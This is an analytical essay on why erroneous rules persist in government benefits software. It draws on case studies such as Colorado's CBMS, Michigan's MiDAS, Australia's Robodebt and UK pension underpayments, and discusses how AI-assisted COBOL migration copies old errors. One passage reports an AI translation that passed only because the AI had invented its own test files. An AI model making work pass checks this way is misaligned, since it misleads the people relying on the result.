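If there was a request, the agency's estimate is the most useful document, provided it is broken down by task. Suppose a state needs 30 weeks for an individually capped supplement: 5 to work out what the program does now, 2 to write the code, 8 to adjust connected programs and 15 to test everything. A tool that wrote the code instantly would save 2 weeks, or 7 percent, while halving the testing time would save 25 percent. Agencies can exaggerate, so researchers should compare the estimate with how long the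 last similar change took.

A stronger test is whether the rules changed when one of the obstacles was removed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the federal government offered $7 billion to states that would make changes such as extending benefits to part-time workers, and Navarrete reports that 39 states made at least some of them. If those 39 don't include any territories or Washington, DC, at least 17 of them must have been using COBOL at the time, because 28 of the 50 states were still using it in 2020. In those states, a lack of money or motive had probably held the old rules in place more firmly than the software had.

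To find out whether someone is defending a rule, researchers can look at rules that changed soon after new leaders took over an agency. A new governor doesn't make code easier to edit, so if a rule ends within months of an election while the software and the budget stay the same, the previous leaders were probably keeping it, or at least declining to fix it. Michigan comes close to this pattern. Dixon reports that its unemployment system had been among the worst designed in the country, and that under a new administration the state became one of the fastest to pay benefits.

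## Checking whether the code matches the law

A lawful rule that lasts for decades in a program might have lasted just as long on paper because the law required it. The law can't explain why a rule persists if no legislature enacted it or the law has since dropped it, so such rules are the clearest evidence that something else, though not necessarily the software, keeps rules in force. Suppose the law in the invented state caps benefits at $400 a week but nobody receives more than $380. If the agency told its programmers to use $400, the program has a fault. If it told them to use $380, the wrong rule is official policy. If the program calculates $400 and caseworkers overwrite it with a figure from an old handbook, the cause is staff error. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare actual payments with both the law and the agency's instructions.

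Time to detection here runs from the first use of the wrong rule until people outside the agency publicly reported the problem. Time to correction runs from that report until the agency stopped applying the rule. It doesn't include repaying people, which often takes much longer.

### Faults in new systems

In September 2004, Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who gets food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other aid. Citron reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that appear in neither federal nor state law. Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some errors gave aid to people who didn't qualify, such as food stamps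 to college students who worked too few hours.

The programmers had mistranslated the policy into code, and the contractor did not test the embedded rules for such mistakes. Colorado tried CBMS in a few counties for twenty days before using it everywhere. Caseworkers reviewed its results, but people tend to trust a computer's answer, and the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. CBMS made up to 11,000 errors a month. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the faults.

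The Denver Post reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, and the state corrected the rule in March 2007, 22 months later. The rule was in one of Colorado's decision tables, outside the main program, so storing rules separately does not guarantee a quick repair.

Citron's footnotes give correction dates for ten wrong rules, including that one. If all ten had been in the system since September 2004, they lasted between 5 and 30 months, with a median of about 18. Some may have entered later and lasted for less time. But the records end in April 2007, so the ten could not include a rule that lasted longer than about 31 months.

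CBMS has lasted far longer than those errors. Colorado was still using it 21 years after the launch and had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update it, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). Correcting the early faults didn't make the system reliable. In a review of mistakes in benefit cases, the Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) found that the system was still using outdated financial information and setting wrong deadlines for replies.

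Michigan's wrong fraud findings also came from a new system. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment insurance fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in importing data, so the agency often accused people without all the information it needed (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). In effect, the system could treat missing data as evidence of fraud, a rule no legislature had passed.

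The harm came from a management decision as well as the faulty import. The agency ran the $47 million system for nearly two years without active human oversight. A caseworker who looked at the files might have noticed that information was missing.

At least 20,000 people were wrongly accused, but the error rate depends on which cases one counts. According to the Associated Press (2017), a state review found that 93 percent of the computer-made fraud findings it examined were wrong. Judges upheld fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, though many of the people who appealed probably had strong cases. In a later review of about 28,000 cases, the agency reversed 47.5 percent of those it had examined so far that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Applying 93 percent to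 all 53,633 cases would give about 50,000 false findings, and 47.5 percent would give about 25,000.

The discovery has no single date, but the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, about 18 months after MiDAS started, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People might have objected sooner if the agency had properly notified them of its decisions. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found inadequate notices in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time.

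The period of false accusations ended in August 2015, and the agency said that employees would double-check the system's findings starting that autumn. The auditor's two critical reports documented the failure, but they came out in February and April 2016, after the false accusations had ended. The agency expected to finish reviewing the old cases in July 2017.

MiDAS later had the opposite fault. On some pandemic claims, it had no code for certain kinds of fraud, such as false eligibility documents, so the agency could not impose the penalties, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). Claimants have little reason to report such an error, so whoever is paying has to find it, and may have the power to insist on a repair. Colorado had to repay the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center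 on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

### Wrong rules that officials chose

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the program worked as officials had designed it. The scheme was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. The program took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that the reported figure was right, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

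Take an invented worker who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half:

```
average income:          26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
income while on benefits:              A$0 a fortnight
inferred undeclared income:            1,000 * 13 = A$13,000
```

The worker has reported everything correctly, but the averaging makes it look as if A$13,000 is missing. The law required the agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so averaging a yearly total was reliable only for people with steady earnings.

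Officials knew this before the scheme began. In November 2014 a manager in the social services department wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

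Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge quoted in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

By the end of 2016, some critics of the scheme had suggested that averaging might be unlawful. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated people. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that another senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. Robodebt resumed and continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law.

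Software made it easy to apply the wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people, but it did little to keep the rule in place. Services Australia lists four successive versions of Robodebt, starting with a pilot called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, and averaging continued through each change of version. Officials were enforcing the rule, so the scheme's four and a half years are not a good measure of how hard code is to change.

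Britain's Ministry of Pensions also used a computer to carry out a policy of its own. *Hacking the Cis-tem* (Hicks, 2019) traces the policy through the ministry's files. From the 1950s to the 1970s, hundreds of transgender people wrote to the government, many of them asking to correct the gender on their National Insurance cards, which workers had to show to employers. The ministry granted some of these requests. In 1962 it introduced a computer to handle the accounts of more than 32 million people, and as it moved more of its work onto computers, it reversed this practice.

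By the mid-1970s the ministry was refusing to change the cards. It told applicants that a change was no longer necessary, because employers no longer had to see the card and men and women mostly paid contributions at the same rates. Meanwhile, it put a marker on the computer account of every person it knew to be transgender. The marker made the account fail a compatibility check and diverted it to a special section, where staff processed it by hand.

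Hicks argues that the ministry was deliberately trying to make benefits harder to get, pointing out that it had written instructions for routine cases and could have programmed them. The files show that the marker was deliberate, but they are weaker evidence of the motive. The ministry restricted access to these people's records because it considered them sensitive, so it may also have wanted fewer staff to see them. Hicks cites no law that required or forbade the marker and gives no date for its removal.

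A similar assumption appears in a newer system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The computer won't do that* (2024) reports that British patients who change the gender marker in their health records also have to change their NHS number, which can separate them from their medical history. This is not evidence that the 1970s rule survived, because the health service and the old pensions ministry used different systems, and designers can make the same assumption independently.

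### Thirty-five years of underpaid pensions

Britain's underpaid state pensions look like the best example of a wrong rule lasting for decades in old software. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) estimated that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid 134,000 people and owed £1,053 million to those it could trace. The earliest error found dated from 1985. Those affected were mostly married women, widows and people over 80, whose pensions should have gone up when a husband retired, a spouse died or they turned 80.

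The auditors attributed the underpayments to repeated human error. Caseworkers who saw that a pension might need to change in future had to set a computer reminder by hand, and some forgot. When reminders did come up, managers often gave priority to new claims. Staff who acted on a reminder made mistakes because they had to consult at least three systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood.

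The software contributed to the underpayments because it kept paying the existing amount unless someone intervened, so any change that staff missed left the pensioner underpaid. This default was correct for most pensioners, and the department instructed staff when to depart from it. Although one could call the default an embedded rule, the case is mainly evidence about what happens when an agency relies on staff to remember work that a program could do.

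The 94,000 affected pensioners who were still alive made up about 0.9 percent of people on the older type of pension, so a random check of 1,000 payments would have included about nine of them. From 2009, however, the department's quality checks covered recent changes to a case, such as a new address, but not whether the whole payment was right. In its separate sampling for fraud and error, the department concentrated on the largest losses, and the amount underpaid in any one year was small. It also did not examine whether individual mistakes had a common cause.

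In early 2020 Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and a financial journalist began sending the Department for Work and Pensions examples that pensioners had brought to them. The department confirmed a significant problem that August and began a systematic review in January 2021. By March 2025 the review had found 130,948 underpayments, worth £804.7 million, and the department declared it complete, according to its *State Pension underpayments* (2025).

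A related underpayment was closer to a fault in the computer systems. Parents who stayed at home with children were supposed to receive credits towards their pensions, but many Child Benefit forms submitted before 2000 did not include a National Insurance number (Pensions Age's *DWP identifies over 12,000 state pension HRP underpayments*). Without that number, the credits did not pass from the Child Benefit computer to the National Insurance computer. The government expected about 194,000 corrections, according to Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach 'vast majority' of mothers*. By March 2025 it had identified only 12,379 underpayments, about 6 percent of that total. Officials knew the cause, but they had to ask people to come forward because the missing numbers were what linked the records.

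### How long detection and correction took

| Case | System | Main cause | Time to detection | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's rule on cancer patients | New | Software fault | About 8 months | 22 months |
| Michigan's fraud findings | New | Software fault and lack of human review | About 18 months | About 4 months to stop, at least 2 years to review old cases |
| Robodebt | New | Official policy | Under 2 years, though officials knew before it began | About 3 years to stop, more than 11 to compensate everyone |
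| UK state pensions | Old and partly manual | Staff error | About 35 years from the earliest known error | About 5 years |
| UK markers on transgender people's accounts | New at the time | Official policy | More than 40 years, until Hicks's study | Unknown |

The software faults have the shortest detection times, though they should have the longest if embedded rules last because nobody can see them. The two cases that stayed out of public view for decades were a staff error and an official policy.

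Whether anyone will notice a mistake's effects seems to matter more. A cancer patient who loses her insurance gets a letter and can complain to a newspaper, but a widow whose pension fails to rise gets the same payment as the week before and has no reason to think it is wrong.

Software faults that are hard to notice should therefore last longer than the ones in Colorado and Michigan, and some evidence suggests they do. France's odd rounding rule may have lasted up to thirty years before anyone outside the tax authority knew of it, and the US tax agency's tests of its new Java programs exposed faults in the old master file. In both cases, people found the oddity because they were rebuilding the software, not because a taxpayer complained.

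More hopefully, the correction times in the table suggest that wrong rules are mostly removed within a few years once somebody notices them, though courts and auditors deserve only part of the credit. In Michigan, the auditor's reports came after the agency had promised human checks, and in Britain, the press and pensioners had exposed the underpayments before the auditors investigated.

Robodebt is the strongest evidence against the hopeful reading. The scheme continued until 2019, even though many tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging and several oversight bodies had held inquiries (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). A tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the agency kept applying the same calculation to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended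 publishing tribunals' first-instance decisions when they raise important points of social security law. It also recommended a system for bringing such cases to senior officials' attention, which suggests that a ruling could easily have no effect beyond the individual case.

Courts do better when they can order a change to the system itself. New York City's benefits software had no menu option for abused immigrants who qualified for food stamps, and in 2006 a federal court ordered the city to fix it. The Texas legislature went further and required by law that the state's benefits software comply with federal law, after a 2007 review found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Citron reports both episodes.

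A wrong rule can keep affecting people after it ends. Australia's Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims in June 2026, and the lawyers handling the claims expect payments to those who asked for individual assessment to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is nearly nine years after the averaging stopped in 2019. A study of how long rules last should use the 2019 date, but a study of the harm they do would need the later one.

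### What the known cases hide

All of these cases are known because somebody found the problem, so they can't show how long undiscovered errors last. Citron's count of Colorado's wrong rules relies largely on the state's release notes, which record repairs and so omit any error that nobody noticed. Citron warns that less dramatic distortions may be more dangerous than a disaster like CBMS because they can go unnoticed.

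A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agency's software contains 100 wrong rules. Fifty are conspicuous, with a hazard rate of detection of 50 percent a year, and fifty are quiet, with a rate of 1 percent. After ten years:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules found | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Average time to detection, rules found so far | 1.9 years | 4.9 years | 2.2 years |
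| Average time to detection, all rules | 2 years | 100 years | 51 years |

The 55 known wrong rules were found after about two years on average. The true average, including the 45 rules still undetected, is more than twenty times as long, so a study of only the known cases would underestimate how long wrong rules last.

Missing records make old errors harder to count. The British pensions department normally deletes its records four years after a pensioner or the pensioner's spouse dies. Many people underpaid in the 1980s and 1990s must have died before 2016, so they are probably missing from the 134,000. The 35-year figure is the age of the earliest error the department had found by 2021, not how long pensioners were typically underpaid.

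None of the five main cases involves a clear software fault in an old system, but this is hard to interpret. Old programs may contain fewer wrong rules because claimants and staff have had decades to find them. Those that remain may go unnoticed. Or an agency may have become used to a wrong result and now treat it as correct, which is a particular risk when it tests new software against the old program's answers. The known scandals can't show which explanation is right, because old systems would cause few scandals under all three.

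A better sample would start with the law, so that quiet errors are counted too. Researchers could pick 300 provisions of a benefits law at random, work out by hand what each requires in a few test cases, and compare the answers with what the system pays. If they found no mismatches, the share of provisions that the system gets wrong would probably be below 1 percent, by the same rule of thumb (3 divided by 300). If they found some, old release notes and payment records could show when each began. Mismatches still in force would enter the data as censored lifetimes.

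## Finding what removes an embedded rule, and what AI translation changes

An embedded rule normally ends when a legislature or agency changes the policy and programmers edit the code to match. A rule nobody knows about can't end that way, but it can end by accident when something forces people to work on the software: a deadline, the loss of support for the machine, or replacement of the system, either all at once or one part at a time. Whether the rule survives that work depends mostly on what the programmers were told to do.

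### Deadlines and the year 2000

Some rules end on a set date unless someone renews them. The $600 unemployment supplement of 2020 stopped in July because the law that created it set that end date and Congress did not extend it. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, sets many of its payment amounts for one year at a time.

The year 2000 was a different kind of deadline, because doing nothing would have broken the program. Many older programs stored years as two digits, which saved memory when memory was expensive. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 by subtraction would have gone wrong overnight:

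```
1999:  99 - 35 = 64
2000:  00 - 35 = -35
```

Everyone knew the date in advance, nobody could postpone it, and a missed repair might stop payments within days. Organisations searched their old programs for code that handled dates, then repaired and tested it, and most essential systems kept working.

There were two main repairs. The thorough one was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file and program that handled a date. The short cut, called *windowing*, kept two digits and guessed the century:

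```
if yy < 20:
    year = 2000 + yy
else:
    year = 1900 + yy
```

This works until the end of 2019. A programmer who chose 20 as the cutoff was counting on someone to replace the program, or repair it properly, within twenty years. In some cases nobody did, and the programs failed in January 2020. Such a program would read 2020 as 1920, so it would again calculate an age of -35 for a person born in 1955 who was about to turn 65.

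The repair is good evidence that a fixed deadline gets programmers to open old code, but not that the deadline removes rules. Programmers had to change how dates worked and leave everything else alone. A benefit cap would have stayed the same in a program that could now run for another twenty years. The failures of 2020 also don't show how long short cuts last, because nobody counted how many programs had used one and been replaced in time.

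The deadline could still help researchers test whether new software makes rules easier to change. Because the calendar set the deadline, an agency that replaced its system in 1999 may have had no plan to change its policies. Researchers could compare its rules ten years later with those of an agency that only repaired the dates in its old system. Agencies chose between repair and replacement, though, so the comparison would need to allow for differences in money and staff.

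### Replacement and the loss of the machine

The US tax agency's CADE project clearly failed. After nine years and over $400 million, it had delivered about 15 percent of its intended capability.

Medicare used COBOL programs called Pricers to calculate payments to hospitals and other providers, and finished converting them to Java in January 2022, according to Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* The hospice program had 4,692 lines and the outpatient program had 18,835. Rosenbaum gives neither the cost nor the starting date, so the project can't be compared with CADE on value for money. The jobs also differed in difficulty, because a Pricer takes in a claim and returns an amount, whereas CADE had to take over the accounts of millions of taxpayers while the agency was still using them.

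Gradual replacement lowers the risk of a bad launch but tends to preserve more of the old design. Until the last old part is gone, each new part has to accept what the old parts send and return output they can use. The tax agency's two new Java programs, for example, still divide their work as the old ones did.

When a manufacturer stops supporting a machine, the agency has to move off it, but it doesn't have to change its rules. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) lists four options for an old COBOL system. *Rehosting* moves the program unchanged to other infrastructure, *refactoring* reorganises the code without changing its behaviour, *rewriting* converts it to a modern language, and *replacing* swaps it for a commercial product. Replacing is the most likely to end the agency's own rules because it is the only option that starts from somebody else's, though the agency can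 still pay the vendor to add the old rules to the new product.

### What AI could translate by late 2026

Automatic translation of COBOL is decades old, but it used to be of limited value. In 2023 Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Fortune that older tools turned tangled COBOL into equally tangled Java. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) still described the performance of language models on old government systems as unproven.

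On February 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that teams using Claude Code, its programming agent, could modernise COBOL systems in "quarters instead of years". It argued that understanding old code had cost more than rewriting it, and that AI could now trace how data moved through a system and document what the system did. Rosenbaum blames the announcement for a $40 billion fall in IBM's market value.

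IBM, which makes the mainframes that run much of this code, replied the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026) argued that translating the code accounts for almost none of the difficulty. An application also depends on the databases, security and transaction software around it, and moving those takes a different kind of engineering. Thomas added that about 40 percent of COBOL doesn't run on mainframes at all. IBM has an obvious interest in this view, but agencies also found, before AI, that testing and connected systems took up more of a migration than writing code did.

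The two companies were partly talking about different things, since a program can move to Java and stay on the mainframe. Thomas's objection therefore matters less to a study of embedded rules than to IBM's customers. Thomas expects AI to strengthen the case for keeping mainframes, because it helps new staff understand old programs. At one social insurance organisation, an IBM tool cut the time to find superfluous COBOL from about eight hours to closer to 30 minutes.

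The test results improved quickly after that. Factory, a company that sells coding agents, tested models from early 2026 and found that they rarely succeeded in migrating COBOL to Java, Rust or C++. The best model on its COBOL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34.8 percent. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced a test in which a model must move a COBOL application to another language without changing its behaviour. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6 percent of attempts at low reasoning effort and 97.9 percent at a higher level. An attempt counted as a success only if the new program passed every hidden test with byte-for-byte identical output.

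An outside test appears to contradict this. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) gave models 40 programs to translate, ten of them from COBOL to Java, and scored the share of hidden tests that the translations passed. The best model scored 69.8 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 65.1 percent. The COBOL programs make up a quarter of the overall score, so their part can be worked out from the published figures:

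```
COBOL score = 4 * overall score - 3 * score on the other 30 programs

Claude Sonnet 5.5:  4 * 69.83 - 3 * 69.8 = 69.9
GPT-6.1 Sol:        4 * 65.12 - 3 * 63.5 = 70.0
GPT 5.5:            4 * 45.16 - 3 * 36.9 = 69.9
```

The three models differ widely on the other programs, but all of them score 70 percent on COBOL, as do many others on the list, and none scores noticeably higher. The simplest explanation is that these models translated seven of the ten COBOL programs almost perfectly and scored zero on the other three. Because strong and weak models share this ceiling, it more likely comes from the tasks or the grading than from the models. If so, the two sets of results are much closer than they look. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests.

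Translation was also cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts cost an average of $6.51 and took about an hour and a half. However, the COBOL programs in this test were open-source or written for the test, and a benefits agency may have hundreds of programs sharing the same files. Cognition (2026), which also sells coding agents, said in April that agents could already rewrite batch programs, because these take a known input and produce a known output. Agents could not yet rewrite systems that serve people live, because there was no safe copy to test against. Overnight benefit runs are batch programs, so they are easier to rewrite than the live screens that caseworkers use during the day.

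Better tools don't guarantee that an agency will use them. In 2025 the cost-cutting office DOGE planned to move the US Social Security Administration off COBOL quickly, but in October 2026 the agency's retirement benefits still depended on it. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) draws on accounts from dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with the agency's former acting head. They described a team that looked for proof of fraud and ignored urgently needed upgrades. Several of its members later became the agency's top technology officials. Because the team apparently neglected the upgrades, the episode is weak evidence about whether AI could have translated the code. But it is consistent with earlier projects, where announced dates were a poor guide to when anything ended.

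### How engineers check that behaviour is preserved

In a behaviour-preserving migration, the old program's output is the standard of correctness. The check usually goes like this:

1. Engineers run the old program on a set of cases and save everything it produces, such as payments, letters and updated records. They may save intermediate values too. When Mistral AI moved a client's scientific software from Fortran to C++, it compared final results and also certain points along the way that the client's engineers had picked.
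2. They add cases until the tests reach as many of the program's *branches* as possible. A branch is one of the paths that a program can take at an "if".
3. They run the new program on the same inputs and compare the outputs, often byte by byte.
4. They trace each difference to its cause and normally change the new program until the difference disappears.
5. They run both programs side by side on real work, and switch off the old one when the results agree for long enough.

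The second step used to take a lot of labour, and AI now does much of it. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes agents that keep trying new inputs, find the condition that stops them from getting deeper into the program, and work out how to get past it. On three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines, the method reached nearly every branch of two and 91.9 percent of the branches of the third, which resembled software in real use. The Java translation matched the COBOL in every accepted test.

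Reaching every branch isn't enough to prove that two programs agree. Take the invented benefit, which pays half of past wages up to $400, and suppose that the old program rounds down to a whole dollar and the new one rounds to the nearest:

```
past wage $700:  old pays $350, new pays $350
past wage $900:  old pays $400, new pays $400
past wage $701:  old pays $350, new pays $351
```

The first two cases cover both branches, below the cap and at the cap, but miss the difference. The test data matter as well. *Mainframe modernization is a verification problem*, from Mechanical Orchard, describes an AI translation that passed its tests because the AI had also invented the test files. The original program read records by an 11-character key and stored numbers in a mainframe format. The translation expected plain text, so real account data would have crashed it. The company sells a rival approach,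 but the remedy is simply to test on copies of real records.

The more thoroughly a new program is checked against the old one, the more of the old program's errors it must copy to pass. Suppose the law caps the benefit at $400 and the old program, by mistake, caps it at $380. A worker who earned $900 gets $380 from the old program, so $380 becomes the right answer in the test. A new program that follows the law pays $400 and fails. Under OpenAI's scoring, a single correction of this kind would turn a successful migration into a failed one. A program that passes therefore carries the wrong cap into a modern language, along with a test suite that fails if anybody later corrects it.

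Engineers do this because, if they corrected the rules during the migration, they could not tell a correction from a new fault. Migrating first and correcting afterwards is safer, provided that somebody makes the corrections. Once the old system is off and the project's budget is spent, an agency has little reason to look for errors that nobody has complained about.

### Recovering the rules and comparing them with the law

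The alternative is to extract the rules from the code, compare each with the law, and write the new program from the corrected list. The test answers then come from the law. In the example, a lawyer would see a cap of $380 next to a statute that sets it at $400, and someone would have to decide what to do.

Extracting rules is harder for AI than translating code, because the old program's output can't show whether a written description of a rule is complete. Rosenbaum's team ran Claude Code, using the Opus 4.6 model, three times on each of two Medicare Pricers. On the larger program, the runs found between 140 and 226 rules. None of them found any rules in the 70-line section that decides whether to pay a claim and limits the patient's share. The longest list included nine wrong dollar amounts, such as $1,300 for a limit that was $1,288.

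The smaller program shows how a description can look right and still change the rule. One section of the hospice code pays a fixed amount, adjusted for local wages, if a claim has more than 0 and fewer than 32 units of care. Claude's description left out the first condition. In an area with average wages, the amount comes to:

```
98.19 * 1.0 + 44.72 = $142.91
```

A program written from that description would pay $142.91 for a claim that included no care. Eleven of the 280 rules the team audited had lost a condition.

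Rosenbaum's company sells a competing tool, and the team had removed the programs' explanatory comments. Newer models had also overtaken Opus 4.6 by the end of 2026, so the exact error rates are out of date. The omission of whole sections is a more general problem, because a reviewer checking the listed rules can't easily notice a missing one. Kalohia's *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* proposes a partial remedy. Conventional software first maps the whole program, and the language model then describes what the map contains, with links in both directions between each requirement and the code. Any code without a link has been left out of the description.

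An agency can also combine the two methods by building a program from the recovered rules and comparing it with the old one. A lawyer can then review each difference, because it might be a mistake in the recovery, an error in the old program, or a choice that the law leaves open.

Answering those questions can be expensive, which may be the main reason to expect agencies to avoid them. If an incorrect cap means 50,000 people a week receive $380 instead of $400, correcting it costs $1 million a week before any back pay. An official can avoid learning about the error by ordering an exact copy of the old software.

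### Law written as code

Another approach is to keep the rules in a form that lawyers and programmers can both read, so that nobody has to recover them later. OpenFisca, free software that began in France, stores the formulas and amounts of tax and benefit law together with the dates on which they apply. It is mainly a tool for calculating entitlements and simulating reforms. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and other researchers developed, puts each piece of code directly below the passage of law it carries out. It also follows the way statutes are written, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. In simplified notation, the invented benefit would look like this:

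```
Section 4. The weekly benefit is half of the past weekly wage.
    benefit = 0.50 * past_weekly_wage

Section 5. As an exception to section 4, no benefit exceeds $400.
    exception to section 4, if 0.50 * past_weekly_wage > 400:
        benefit = 400
```

If the program used 380, a reader would see the mismatch between two adjacent lines. If the legislature repealed section 5, the programmer would know which code to delete. In an ordinary COBOL program, the same cap might appear in a dozen places with no reference to section 5 in any of them.

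This should shorten the life of wrong rules more than that of lawful ones. Making the code easier to read won't lead legislators to change a $400 cap they are content with. Programmers still have to define terms such as "past weekly wage", which the statute may not do, but the method makes their choice visible to anyone who reads the code. Before an agency with an old system can use the method, it has to either write the law out afresh or recover the rules from what it already has.

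### Shorter lives or renewed ones

Cheaper translation could make embedded rules disappear sooner by removing the obstacles to changing them. It could also make them last longer by moving them out of ageing programs that agencies would otherwise have had to rethink. The earlier model of a rule's hazard rate shows the conditions for each outcome. All the inputs below are invented.

| Scenario | Systems replaced per year | Rules lost in each replacement | Rules ended by policy per year | Half-life of a rule |
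|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, mostly faithful replacement | 3% | 5% | 2% | 32 years |
| Fast, exact copying | 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 34 years |
| Fast, exact copying, and changes become easier | 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 23 years |
| Fast redesign that drops half the rules | 10% | 50% | 2% | 10 years |

Replacing systems three times as often makes rules last slightly longer if the copies are more exact. Their half-life falls only if people also use the new software to change more rules, or if agencies redesign systems instead of copying them.

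Exact copying looks like the default. OpenAI's test rewards it, and Anthropic's guide recommends tests that check for output identical to the old COBOL's, while leaving staff to decide which cases need a closer look. An agency can also write "identical output" into a contract, and anyone can check whether the contractor achieved it, whereas establishing that a program is faithful to the law takes lawyers, time and arguments.

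There is less evidence on whether lawmakers would then change more rules. Expected delays deterred Congress in 2020, so faster programming should make some reforms possible. If AI did the reading and coding instantly and halved the work on connected systems and testing, the invented 30-week estimate for an individually capped supplement would fall to 11.5 weeks. That is still too slow for an emergency like March 2020, but quick enough for a legislature that plans a year ahead. Faster programming makes no difference to rules that nobody is trying to change, which may be most of them.

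Errors that nobody has noticed are the most likely to be carried into a new system. People found the oddities in French and US tax software while rebuilding it. An AI agent can now make the new program match the old one without any official reading an explanation of what the old one does, which removes one of the few ways such errors came to light. The same agents could compare every recovered rule with the statute at little extra cost, but an agency would have to ask for that and be willing to pay to correct the errors they found.

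## Comparing legacy systems with AI systems

Agencies can use AI to apply their rules as well as to translate the programs that contain them. A benefits office might use a model to decide from each claim whether the worker had a good reason for quitting, then pass the answer to the program that calculates the payment. The office would then depend on *AI infrastructure*, meaning AI models and the instructions, training data, tests and connected systems through which institutions use them. Some of these parts change every few months and others may last for decades, so how long a rule lasts depends partly on which part contains it.

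### Where a rule can sit

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text. No single weight contains the $400 cap from the hypothetical unemployment benefit, so nobody can find the cap and edit it as a programmer would in legacy code. A developer changes what a model does by default by training it further or releasing another model.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow that description. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, for its Claude models, is called a constitution. The institution using the model adds its own instructions in ordinary language, which its software sends to the model with each claim. If the cap were in those instructions, an official could change it by editing one sentence.

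Training data can contain a rule that nobody wrote down. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes explicit methods, which turn a value into a formula or logical rule, from implicit ones, which rely on patterns in data. If an office trained a model on ten years of caseworkers' decisions, the model would pick up the caseworkers' habits, including any that broke the law. To remove a habit, the office would have to find the decisions that show it, replace them and train the model again.

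Tests also contain rules, because each pairs a case with an answer that somebody considers right. The connected software includes the claim form, the claimant database and the payment program, which are legacy systems at many agencies.

| Where the rule sits | What changing it takes | How long versions have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer trains or releases another model | About 12 to 30 months for models with published dates |
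| Developer's written principles | Staff agree on new text, then train models on it | Six weeks to eight months for recent editions of OpenAI's, under three years for Anthropic's earlier list |
| Institution's instructions | Somebody edits the text and retests | No public record |
| Training data | Somebody replaces examples and trains again | No public record |
| Tests | Somebody decides on new right answers | No public record |
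| Connected software | Programmers edit and retest it | Half-life of 24 or 54 years for state unemployment systems, depending on the start date |

AI developers publish dates for models and principles because customers need those dates. An agency has little reason to announce that it has rewritten a test, so there is no data on the parts of AI systems that are most like embedded rules.

### How long models last

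Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for Claude models, many of which have a date in their names. Eleven retired models lasted between 12 and 25 months from the date in their names, with a median of 14. Two others are more than a year old and still in service. Including them as censored lifetimes raises the median to just under 16 months, so censoring matters much less here than it did for federal systems.

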